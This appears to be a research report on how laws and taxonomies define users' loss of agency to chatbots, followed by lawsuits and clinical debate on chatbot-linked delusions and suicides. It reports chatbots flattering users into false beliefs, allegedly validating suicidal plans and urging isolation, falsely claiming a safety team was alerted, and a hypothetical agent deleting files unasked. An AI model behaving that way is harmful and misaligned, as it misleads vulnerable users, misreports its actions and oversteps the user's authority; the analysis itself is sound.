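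A user's growing dependence on a chatbot would not normally count as a serious incident. It might if it led to a psychotic breakdown, which could be serious harm to health, or if the company had breached a fundamental right. Even then, Article 73 would often not apply, because many chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act. The provider of the underlying model might have to report the case under Article 55 if it learned of it and could link it to the model.

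The public might never see these reports, because companies send them to the authorities and the Act does not require anyone to combine or publish them. That is a pity for research on users' judgment, since the reports could contain far more detail than a news story. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites a draft of the EU's code of practice in which companies commit to reconstructing the chain of events and describing the outputs that led to the incident. But Paeth and colleagues warn that companies may not have kept adequate logs, or may have lost them.

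California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These incidents are catastrophic harms, certain security breaches or losses of control that injure or kill people, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. They do not include a user's loss of agency. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, is also limited to a few large developers and extreme events.

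SB 243, another California law, comes closer because it deals with companion chatbots. Since January 2026, operators have had to maintain a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, and to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. As signed in October 2025, the law also requires operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year, and describe their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts.

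These reports will draw on the companies' own records, so they should include cases that no journalist would have found. But the number of referrals could rise because more users are in distress, because the software has become better at detecting distress, or because the service has grown. Calculating a rate would require the number of users, and interpreting it would require knowing how many cases the software missed. The reports also don't have to cover dependence, false beliefs or decisions that users made on a chatbot's advice. If an operator's users gradually stopped deciding things for themselves, the operator would probably have nothing to report under any of these laws unless those users also came to some other harm.

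## What it means for a user to lose agency

Only one of the 178 autonomy codes in Li and colleagues' study is for loss of agency. According to the breakdown that Li and Bickersteth presented, 108 of the others are for impersonation and 69 are for loss of intellectual property or personality rights. Personality rights give people control over the commercial use of their name, face or voice.

### How impersonation became an autonomy harm

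Li and colleagues took the category from AIAAIC's taxonomy, in which Abercrombie and colleagues define an autonomy harm as a loss or restriction of someone's ability or right to make decisions and to control their identity or output.

This grouping has some logic. When a company clones an actor's voice for an advert, the actor loses the choice of whether to appear in it. But the actor can still understand the situation, decide what to do and hire a lawyer. If a chatbot convinces someone that their family is spying on them, that person may not be able to do any of these things.

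The definition also applies to organisations. If a record company complained that an AI developer had copied its songs, a coder could record a harm to autonomy even though the copying hadn't impaired anyone's judgment.

A taxonomy from SCSP, a US think tank, divides these harms differently. It lists loss of autonomy and identity theft as separate kinds of emotional or psychological injury, and describes loss of autonomy as users having involuntary thoughts or feelings, or acting out of character or against their will. If Li and colleagues had put impersonation under psychological harm, as SCSP does with identity theft, autonomy would have had 70 codes and psychological harm 177, which would have changed which category was largest.

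Of the study's 802 codes, one is for agency loss and six are for manipulation, over-reliance and addiction, which AIAAIC classes as psychological. Together they make up just under 1% of the codes. Another 68 are for spreading misconceptions or false beliefs, which can affect people's decisions, but a coder could apply that label to a fake news photograph without knowing whether anyone had believed it.

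### Three definitions of agency loss

AIAAIC defines agency loss as the loss of a person's, group's or organisation's ability to make informed decisions or pursue goals. The definition covers this result whatever its cause, so a lie, an honest mistake or a locked account could all lead to agency loss. It doesn't specify how long the loss must last. Jake Moffatt, whom Air Canada's chatbot misinformed about refunds, made one uninformed decision but kept his general ability to make informed ones. A lenient coder could therefore label his case as agency loss while a strict coder might not.

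The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository* defines its subdomain 5.2, "loss of human agency and autonomy", mainly by its causes. Either people delegate key decisions to AI systems, or the systems make decisions that reduce human control. The definition lists the effects only as possibilities: people may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or become "cognitively enfeebled". This makes sense in a classification of risks, but it means that 5.2 also covers someone who delegates an important decision and is happy with the outcome.

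*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study with 272 participants, uses the same definition. In a Delphi study, experts can revise their answers after seeing those of the group. One participant wrote that "agency-eroding uses" had already caused losses of more than $10,000 by 2025. This expert measured the damage in money, as courts and incident databases do, presumably because lost agency has no obvious unit.

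The broadest definition comes from Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, the taxonomy that AIAAIC's comparison calls SHAS. For them, agency loss occurs when the use or abuse of an algorithmic system reduces autonomy. They don't define autonomy at that point, so a reader has to work out its meaning from examples:

- An algorithm profiles people and keeps them from basic services, and they have no good way to contest its decision.
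- A recommendation feed changes how people see themselves, in some cases by promoting disordered eating or white supremacy.
- Creators make their work more conventional so that a platform will keep showing it.
- A photo app shows someone a picture of their dead mother during the working day, and they struggle to concentrate afterwards.

Shelby and colleagues finished gathering their evidence in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release. Most of their examples involve systems that judge people or choose what they see. A user who asks a chatbot for advice fits this pattern less easily.

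Definitions of over-reliance vary too. AIAAIC defines it as excessive belief in a system's accuracy or other qualities. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's subdomain 5.1, "overreliance and unsafe use", also includes users who treat a system as human and become emotionally or materially dependent on it, which AIAAIC would call addiction.

Neither definition explicitly compares the user's trust with the system's reliability, though this comparison seems essential, because someone who trusts a calculator completely is not relying on it too much. A clearer definition of over-reliance is trusting or depending on a system more than its reliability warrants.

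### Having options and having reasons of one's own

Philosophers usually describe autonomy as the capacity to act on beliefs, values and reasons that are in some important sense one's own. *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2023) separates two dimensions of autonomy, agency and authenticity. Agency is the practical ability to make choices and carry them out, which requires meaningful options. Authenticity means that the beliefs, values and motives behind a choice are the person's own and not the product of manipulation or deception. Prunkl's definition of agency is narrower than AIAAIC's, which covers uninformed decisions as well as blocked goals.

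A person can lose options without losing the ability to act on their own reasons, and vice versa. American doctors who follow NarxCare's opioid scores because they fear for their licences may know what they would rather prescribe. Their reasons are their own, but the law has made one of their options dangerous. A user whom a chatbot has flattered into leaving a good job may have plenty of options and still not be acting on their own reasons. More options would help the doctors but probably not the user.

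Authenticity is difficult to define because parents, friends and advertisers shape everyone's values. Some theories, following the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, count a desire as a person's own if the person has reflected on it and identifies with it, whatever the desire is for. Other theories also restrict what the desire can be for, so a desire to be enslaved, for example, might never count as autonomous.

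Manipulation is the most obvious threat to authenticity. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they make them. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it. Susser and colleagues compare manipulation with four other kinds of influence:

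- **Persuasion** offers people reasons that they can assess for themselves.
- **Coercion** restricts people's options until only one makes sense, and they usually know that it is happening.
- **Deception** is a form of manipulation that plants false beliefs. For example, someone might get their partner to clean the house by lying about a visit from the partner's mother.
- **Nudging** changes the setting in which people choose, and is only sometimes manipulative. A nutrition label openly gives information, while a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level may be relying on people not to notice.

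AIAAIC has a single category for coercion and manipulation but defines it as covert influence, which describes only manipulation.

The requirement of intent is hard to apply to chatbots. Training on users' ratings can make a model sycophantic, so that it tends to agree with people or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Users may not notice the flattery, and it exploits an ordinary human weakness, but often nobody intended it. An expert in the Delphi study rated developers of general-purpose AI "primarily responsible" because their design choices determine how much autonomy people keep. But a developer who carelessly trains a flattering model seems negligent rather than manipulative.

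*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* also treats manipulation as a harm to autonomy in itself. A reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, rejects this, arguing that people can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. For example, the partner who cleaned the house because of a lie may still be firmly in charge of their own life. According to the reply, only empirical tests can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. If that is right, even a complete count of manipulative chatbots would not show how many users had lost agency.

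### Situational disempowerment

A definition for use with real conversations comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of chats with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that:

1. the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate
2. the person's value judgments are not authentic to their values
3. the person's actions do not fit their values

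An interaction with an AI assistant disempowers someone to the extent that it moves them in any of these directions. Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean deeper principles that guide a person across many situations, as opposed to passing preferences.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The first condition applies if an assistant leads the person to think the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. The second applies if the person knows about the species but the conversation subtly pressures them into putting economic needs first. The third applies if the person values the forest, asks the assistant to write a public comment for lack of time, and gets one that doesn't express their position. The definition doesn't require anyone to intend the harm, so a comment that goes wrong through simple error still counts.

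"Situational" here means that Sharma and colleagues take a person's circumstances as given, so a prisoner with very few options can count as empowered and a millionaire as disempowered. In Prunkl's terms, the definition focuses on authenticity, adds accurate beliefs, and leaves out much of agency. A patient who cannot get pain medication because of a NarxCare score has lost something important, but may still see the situation clearly and act on their own values within it.

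Sharma and colleagues also distinguish situational disempowerment from three things that people often associate with losing agency:

- **Deference:** Children defer to their parents, and some adults choose relationships in which another person has authority over them. This is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions that conflict with the person's values.
- **Deskilling:** People with GPS may lose the ability to navigate by the stars, but they can still go where they want. A lost skill matters if the person needed it to see the world accurately, judge what is important to them or act accordingly.
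- **Behaviour change:** Most technology changes what people do, usually by design. The change is disempowering only if it makes their beliefs less accurate or their actions less true to their values.

This definition concerns outcomes, while AIAAIC's concerns abilities. The person with the misleading public comment was disempowered without losing any ability, because they could have written a better comment. Someone who has forgotten how to weigh a difficult decision but keeps receiving good advice may have lost an ability without yet being disempowered.

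Transcripts rarely reveal a person's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly look for the potential for disempowerment. They compare the situation to visiting a doctor, who controls the patient's access to drugs and much of what the patient understands about their illness. This control creates the potential for disempowerment, but actual disempowerment occurs only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers their best interests. In a chat, later regret can be a sign of actual disempowerment. A lack of expressed regret proves little, since users who regret a decision may never return to tell the chatbot.

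The first condition is probably too broad. Under this definition, a chatbot that gives the wrong date for a battle makes its user slightly more disempowered. Sharma and colleagues chose the three conditions because each can lead to actions that people later regret, but a wrong date seldom will. Limiting the condition to beliefs that matter to a decision would bring it closer to the ordinary meaning of disempowerment.

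### Six hard cases

Whether a person has lost agency depends on the definition used. The table shows the most likely answer in each case, assuming no further harm.

| Case | AIAAIC's agency loss | MIT's 5.2 | Shelby and colleagues' agency loss | Dimension affected, in Prunkl's terms | Manipulation | Situational disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake victim | No | No | Possibly | Possibly agency | No | No |
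| Scam victim | Yes | No | Possibly | Authenticity | Yes | Yes |
| User who knowingly defers | No | Yes, for key decisions | Unclear | Neither | No | Potential only |
| User who depends on a companion bot | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly both | Only if the design covertly exploits the user | Higher risk only |
| User misled by an honest error | Arguably | No | Unlikely | Authenticity, read broadly | No | Yes |
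| User whose agent acts without asking | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Agency | No | Only if the action conflicts with the user's values |

In one of Li and colleagues' autonomy incidents, students impersonated a school principal in a racist deepfake. He suffered a serious wrong, but the fake did not distort his own beliefs or values. He could lose his job, which would leave him with fewer options and might prevent him from pursuing his goals. Without such consequences, only Shelby and colleagues' definition might cover the case, because it is so broad. Most definitions of agency loss would therefore exclude the most common kind of harm in the autonomy category.

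The scam victim is a much clearer case. If the mother in Kastoria had believed the cloned voice and paid, the scammers would have covertly exploited her fear for her daughter to make her act on a false belief. Subdomain 5.2 doesn't fit because she delegated nothing to an AI system, and the MIT scheme has a separate subdomain for fraud. She would meet Sharma and colleagues' definition of a disempowered person, but their study of chats with an assistant could not have included her because she never used one.

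Dependence on a companion bot is harder to judge. Suppose a lonely man talks to one every evening and gradually stops seeing his friends. AIAAIC would probably classify this as addiction, and MIT as over-reliance. Sharma and colleagues call attachment and dependence "amplifying factors", which make disempowerment more likely without being examples of it. To judge whether the man is disempowered, they would ask whether he sees his situation accurately and is living as he thinks he should.

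His own answer may be unreliable. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of human-computer interaction research, reports a concern that constantly available AI leaves people less able to sustain relationships with other people. If the man finds friendship harder, he may decide that he never much wanted friends. The philosopher Jon Elster called this an adaptive preference, and compared it to the fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes and decides it doesn't want them. The man would then sincerely report that his life matches his values, and the test for situational disempowerment could miss what had happened.

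Nobody tried to deceive Moffatt, so the case was an honest error rather than manipulation. The MIT AI Risk Initiative would put it under false or misleading information instead of 5.2 (loss of human agency and autonomy). The lack of intent made little difference to Moffatt, who would have booked the same flight after a deliberate lie about the refund. Intent matters for deciding whom to blame and how to prevent a repeat, but a definition of harm to users should probably not depend on it.

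The last case concerns AI agents. Prunkl's *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI* considers whether systems that work without supervision pose a risk to human autonomy. They don't necessarily, since an agent that sorts a user's photos overnight, as instructed, works alone but takes no decision away from anyone. If it also deletes the user's home directory, it has made a decision that belonged to the user, bypassing their judgment rather than manipulating them.

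Suppose, however, that the agent deletes some old files without asking, and the user would have agreed. Sharma and colleagues' third condition includes actions taken on a person's behalf, but this deletion fits the user's values, so it doesn't count as disempowering. *EEFA* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, would still count it against the agent. Its measure of "autonomy preservation" includes whether an agent stays within its assigned scope, seeks confirmation and lets the user intervene. This approach seems better for agents, because one that never asks will eventually guess wrong.

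None of the definitions fits all six cases well. AIAAIC's comes closest, but it should specify that the goals are the person's own, since a user can pursue a goal that a chatbot has talked them into. Agency loss would then mean losing the ability to make informed decisions and pursue one's own goals.

### Is willing deference a harm?

The user who knowingly defers divides the definitions most sharply. Suppose a woman has two job offers and asks a chatbot which to take. She knows that it can be wrong, but she finds such decisions exhausting and follows its answer. Subdomain 5.2 covers her because she delegated a key decision. The argument that she has not lost any agency runs as follows:

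1. An AI system takes away people's agency only if it leads them to false beliefs, to value judgments that are not their own, or to actions that conflict with their values.
2. Someone who understands what the system is and freely chooses to follow it is acting on their own judgment.
3. That judgment extends to what the system decides, just as a passenger who chooses a taxi also accepts the driver's route.
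4. Willing deference therefore doesn't take away a person's agency.

The argument fits common sense. People often defer to doctors, accountants and spouses, and a definition that counted all of this as harm would be useless. Sharma and colleagues also say they do not want to pathologise deference.

**Premise 1** leaves out power. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a free person as someone who is not subject to another's arbitrary power. On this view, a slave whose owner lets him do as he pleases is still unfree, because the owner could change his mind. A company can likewise alter its chatbot overnight, and the change would affect a user who takes every decision to it. But the woman with the job offers can close the window and ask a friend, while a slave cannot leave his owner. The objection is stronger the harder it is for a user to stop using the chatbot.

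The premise also leaves out lost abilities. If the woman defers to the chatbot for years, she may become unable to tell whether a job suits her. She needs that ability to notice when the chatbot's advice is wrong for her, so supporters of the argument can't easily dismiss its loss as no worse than forgetting how to navigate by the stars. Losing it could be disempowering under Sharma and colleagues' own account of deskilling.

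Premise 2 is true by definition if "understands" and "freely" are defined strictly enough, but it may then describe few real users. Someone who turns to a chatbot during a divorce or a mental health crisis may be unable to judge how far to trust it. Sharma and colleagues warn that deference is more likely to cause harm without informed consent or adequate safeguards. The chatbot may also have encouraged the user's wish to defer by being agreeable and always available.

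Philosophers would disagree about whether the woman's choice is autonomous. If autonomy only requires people to identify with their desires on reflection, her choice is autonomous as long as she has reflected and still wants to defer. Some theories also require a minimum of self-respect, so a person who regards her own judgment as worthless might not qualify even after reflecting. Neither view implies that one decision about a job is a problem.

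**Premise 3** is the weakest because the taxi passenger has already chosen the destination. A driver who knows the roads can find a better route, but doesn't know better than the passenger where the passenger should want to go. Asking a chatbot which job pays more after tax is like asking about the route. When the woman asks which job to take, the answer depends partly on how much she cares about money, free time and living near her parents. Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover such values for themselves, and that even a well-meaning AI risks disempowering them if it substitutes its own values.

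This doesn't rule out advice about values, which people have always sought from friends and priests. A good adviser can help someone discover what they care about, and a chatbot could too, by asking questions before recommending anything. The premise fails when the system supplies the values and the user doesn't notice.

A user who lets AI make one decision also hasn't consented to it making all the later ones. *AI-Mediated Self* describes a concern that people gradually transfer responsibility to AI and become morally passive. A user may start by letting AI choose restaurants, then let it handle difficult emails, and eventually let it decide whether they should leave a partner, without ever choosing to hand over such personal decisions.

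The argument's conclusion is only about the agency of the person who defers, so even if it succeeds for each user, widespread deference could harm other people. One expert in the Delphi study imagined people delegating more and more decisions to tools from the same two companies, which would give the owners increasing influence over society. This could happen even if everyone deferred willingly.

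The argument is sound when deference is informed, limited and easy to reverse, especially on questions of fact or method. It is much less convincing when users defer about what they value, or can no longer do without the system. Sharma and colleagues found that users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations more highly than others, and acknowledged that this could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". We therefore can't tell whether a user has lost agency from their approval during a conversation alone. It would be more informative to ask the woman a year later whether she would make the same choice again, and whether she could now make it without the chatbot.

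## Documented cases: conversations that changed what users believed and chose

For three weeks in May 2025, Allan Brooks, a small-business owner in Cobourg, Ontario, believed that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. He had developed the theory with ChatGPT in a conversation of about a million words. He later rejected it and sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer. His own rejection of the theory makes his case unusually clear evidence of displaced judgment. In several other well-known cases, the user died, and relatives had to work out what had happened from the chat logs.

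Most of these cases are lawsuits, and a complaint gives one side's account. Chat logs can show what a chatbot wrote, but it is harder to determine whether its words changed the user's judgment, and even harder to determine whether they caused a death.

### Allan Brooks

Brooks began using ChatGPT in 2023 to draft emails and help with work, according to Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025). The trouble began when Brooks, at home with his eight-year-old son, asked ChatGPT about the number pi and added some thoughts of his own, according to Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026). ChatGPT praised these as insights and helped him turn them into a theory that supposedly threatened the encryption protecting the internet. Brooks contacted government agencies to warn them. The Logic reports that ChatGPT also told him at least one national security agency was probably watching him.

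Brooks had doubts throughout. Hill and Freedman (2025) analysed the conversation for *The New York Times* in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* and found that he had asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and that it had reassured him each time. He was trying to make an informed decision but kept checking the claim with the source that had misled him. He stopped believing the theory when he took it to Google's Gemini, which debunked it. ChatGPT then admitted misleading him and said that OpenAI's safety team had been alerted, a claim that the complaint says was also false.

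Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, studied the whole conversation (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). He ran OpenAI's tools for detecting unhealthy replies on more than 200 of ChatGPT's messages. They flagged 83% for "over-validation" (CP24, 2025). More than 85% showed unwavering agreement with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. The figures come without a comparison to ordinary conversations, and agreement is only a fault when the user is wrong, though Brooks was wrong for most of the three weeks.

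The transcript shows that ChatGPT repeatedly endorsed a false theory, and Brooks's emails to officials suggest that he believed it. He and six other plaintiffs sued in November 2025. His claims that the product was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn him are untested. OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. That doesn't quite answer his complaint, since he seemed excited rather than distressed for most of the three weeks.

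### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died by suicide in California on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, he started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish. By late autumn he was telling it that he felt lonely and anxious and that life was meaningless. ChatGPT allegedly replied that this mindset "makes sense in its own dark way".

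The complaint alleges that his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT answered that his brother had met only the version of him he chose to show, while it had seen everything. In the following months, it allegedly discussed methods of suicide with him and validated his plans.

In one exchange especially relevant to agency, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his intentions in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to, and suggested that their conversation should be the first place where someone really saw him. If the quotation is fair, Adam still had his own goal of getting someone to intervene, and ChatGPT steered him away from a step that might have achieved it.

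OpenAI responded in November 2025 that the full chats show that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had shown risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. Futurism quotes the company attributing any harm to his "misuse" of the product, and PolitiFact notes that OpenAI's terms prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The misuse argument may matter in court, but it has little bearing on whether ChatGPT displaced a suicidal teenager's judgment.

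Some of the figures cited by both sides are less informative than they look. The family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *7 ways we're trusting AI too much*). That count presumably includes many of the referrals to help that OpenAI cites in its defence. A hundred referrals also might have had little effect among thousands of messages that made it more attractive to confide in ChatGPT than in a person.

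The cause of the rise in his use is also unclear. The complaint links it to February 2025, when OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content, but a boy whose depression was getting worse might have written more under the old rules as well. OpenAI also disputes the claim that ChatGPT isolated him. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company says Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. Both accounts could be true, because someone can seek help from others and still be encouraged to keep secrets from them.

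In a blog post published the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows longer, so a model that first recommends a helpline might later give an answer that breaks its rules. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes the post. The acknowledgment makes the family's account more plausible, but it doesn't show that the safeguards failed in this way for Adam.

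### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had formed a romantic attachment to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the service's developer, Character Technologies, in October 2024. Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023. Within about two months, according to Garcia's complaint, he had become withdrawn, was spending more time alone in his room and had left his school's basketball team.

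The complaint quotes sexualised conversations and a final exchange in which Sewell told the character he would come home to her and the chatbot urged him to do so. In hindsight, he may have been referring to suicide, but the chatbot may have been continuing a romantic story. The messages are therefore better evidence of attachment than of deliberate encouragement to die. They also don't show that he mistook the character for a real person, since a user can know that a character is software and still organise his life around it.

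Character Technologies denied the allegations and argued that the US Constitution protected its chatbot's output as free speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the claims proceed, but no jury heard them. In January 2026 Garcia reached a settlement with the company, its two founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good reason to reopen the case, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) explains.

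The settlement doesn't establish that the chatbot caused the death, and it ended the best chance so far for a court to examine the full evidence. The public record consists of the mother's complaint, the company's denial and selected messages.

### Two cases from 2026

Darian DeCruise, a college student in Georgia, sued OpenAI in early 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, convinced him that he was a prophet. According to his complaint, it told him he would grow closer to God if he followed a series of steps, which involved cutting himself off from everyone and everything except ChatGPT. He was later hospitalised and diagnosed with bipolar disorder. He blames ChatGPT's design, which he says fostered emotional dependence, and its failure to recommend medical help.

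The diagnosis is easier to verify than the rest. DeCruise's lawyers can present it as an injury, but OpenAI could reply, as it did to the Raines, that the illness came first and explains both the beliefs and the heavy use.

Mathias Habib, from Rabieh in Lebanon, died at 15. His father, Charbel, is among the families suing OpenAI, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). Charbel says ChatGPT made Mathias believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. The words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for a life well lived, came up 32 times in three sessions. Mathias wrote on the back of a painting that "the flourishing mind suffers" in the presence of man.

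Brooks and DeCruise came to believe false things about the world. Mathias, according to his father, adopted a view about what kind of life was open to him, which is closer to the value judgments that Sharma and colleagues worry about. ChatGPT's influence is also harder to prove in his case. A word count doesn't show who introduced the idea or what ChatGPT said about it, and 15-year-olds have long drawn bleak conclusions from philosophy without using a chatbot.

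### Where the lawsuits stand

On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The cases in the court's order (Superior Court of California, 2026) include Raine and DeCruise, and Tech Justice Law confirms that Brooks's suit joined the same proceeding. By July there were about two dozen suits. Lawyers told the court that the number could soon reach 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026).

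The Habib suit followed on 14 October, and its lawyers expect it to join the others. Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits the same day, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). At the start of December, the families were still disputing whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible at all.

### Five recurring steps

The cases differ in the user's age, the product and the outcome, but the accounts follow a similar course:

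1. **Disclosure:** The user moves from practical questions to something personal. Adam went from chemistry homework to his loneliness, while Brooks shared a theory that mattered to him.
2. **Agreement:** The chatbot affirms what the user has said. With Adam this meant treating hopelessness as reasonable, and with Brooks it meant calling amateur mathematics a breakthrough.
3. **Escalation:** The conversations become longer or more frequent, and the claims become larger. Brooks's theory grew into a matter of national security.
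4. **Withdrawal:** Other people lose influence. Sewell left his team, and DeCruise was allegedly told to disconnect from everyone.
5. **Action:** The user does something because of the belief or attachment, such as contacting the authorities or, in the worst cases, ending their life.

Withdrawal is probably the most important step for agency, because other people are the usual check on a mistaken belief. It is also the step with the least support in Brooks's case. He kept consulting ChatGPT instead of an independent source, but he was still writing to experts and officials, and one outside opinion ended the episode.

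Users' actions can also harm other people. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Connecticut in August 2025. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT, which she never used, reinforced his delusions about her over several months (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). Soelberg's estate is bringing a separate federal suit over his own death, which a judge allowed to proceed in April 2026 (Daily Journal, 2026). In another suit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients (*OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, Bloomberg Law, 2026).

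The harm can also be quite minor. In April 2025 Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles, went to a beach to meet a soulmate called Aven, who never came. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* (2026) presents her experience as a delusion that ChatGPT fed. She decided to go because of a false belief, but nobody died or went to court over that evening.

The similarity between the accounts is weaker evidence than it seems. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy and litigation group, represents the Raines, Brooks and the Habib family, and lawyers arguing that a product is defective have a reason to describe each case as the same predictable process. Lawsuits also leave out users who lost interest after a chatbot agreed with their odd idea.

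The order of the steps doesn't establish the cause either. Someone who is becoming manic may sleep less, write for hours, develop grand ideas and avoid sceptical friends without a chatbot's encouragement. The log would still show escalation and withdrawal in much the same order.

### What clinicians dispute

"AI psychosis" is a popular label rather than a diagnosis. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can include hallucinations, disorganised thinking and delusions, which are false beliefs held firmly despite clear evidence against them. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, has pointed out that the reported cases mostly involve delusions without the other symptoms, so "AI-associated delusions" is a more accurate name.

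Clinicians disagree less about whether chatbots can make things worse than about whether they can start an illness in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. There are roughly three possibilities:

- The chatbot **causes** the delusion in a person who would not have developed one.
- It **worsens** an illness that is already present or beginning, for example by supplying arguments for a suspicion.
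- It **accompanies** the illness, giving the person something to write to and a subject for delusions that would have taken another form.

In a 2023 editorial, *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Generate Delusions in Individuals Prone to Psychosis?*, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots could fuel delusions in people already prone to psychosis, because a conversation can feel like talking to a person while the user knows it is not, and the conflict could feed delusional thinking. In *Delusions by design?* (2025), Morrin and colleagues examined publicly reported cases and found that chatbots can mirror and amplify grandiose or paranoid ideas. They considered it unclear whether this can produce psychosis in someone with no existing vulnerability.

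*"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre et al., 2025) provides more detailed evidence from the case of a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had no history of psychosis or mania, and her doctors could read the chats, in which the chatbot had assured her that she wasn't crazy. But she had also gone without sleep and was taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, said in 2025 that he had seen 12 people that year who were hospitalized after losing touch with reality in connection with AI use. He also described AI as one factor, along with sleep loss, drugs and mood disorders.

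The lawsuits also involve users with and without a known history of mental illness. A Wisconsin man with no previous diagnosis of mental illness says that ChatGPT led to his spending more than 60 days in hospital with manic episodes and delusions (Steakin, 2025, *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis*). A California man who already had bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT made his delusions worse (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

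Users with no diagnosis may still have been vulnerable, so the first kind of case isn't necessarily better evidence that chatbots cause illness. Bipolar disorder, for example, often first appears in the late teens or twenties, when many people also use chatbots heavily. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would have their first episode during a period of heavy use by coincidence.

Brooks doesn't fit any of the three possibilities well. He abandoned his belief soon after a different chatbot contradicted it, whereas people with delusions usually explain such evidence away. He may have been more like the victim of an elaborate but unintended hoax, believing something absurd because a source he trusted kept confirming it. If so, a chatbot can displace a user's judgment without making them ill, and such cases would not appear in clinical records.

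There is good evidence that chatbots worsen some people's delusions, but not that they cause psychosis in healthy people. Plaintiffs in the lawsuits have to show causation because a court must decide who is liable, but a finding of agency loss doesn't require showing that the chatbot caused the illness. If ChatGPT turned a user's passing suspicion into a conviction that they acted on, it damaged their ability to make an informed decision, even if they were already unwell.

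### A taxonomy of companion behaviour

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) classifies what the chatbot did, whereas AIAAIC and the MIT AI Risk Initiative classify what happened to the victim. The researchers collected public posts from March 2017 to March 2023 on a Reddit forum for users of the companion chatbot Replika. Many users had shared screenshots of their chats, which yielded 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 people.

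The first codebook for the Replika study was based on existing harm taxonomies and included loss of agency. Two researchers tried it on 400 excerpts and found that it mostly covered bad outcomes and missed problems specific to relationships, such as manipulation and infidelity. The team replaced it with a list of behaviours that had no category for loss of agency. The new list suited the material better, because screenshots show what Replika wrote but seldom what happened to the user.

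The final list has 13 behaviours in six categories. The percentages are shares of all the harmful instances:

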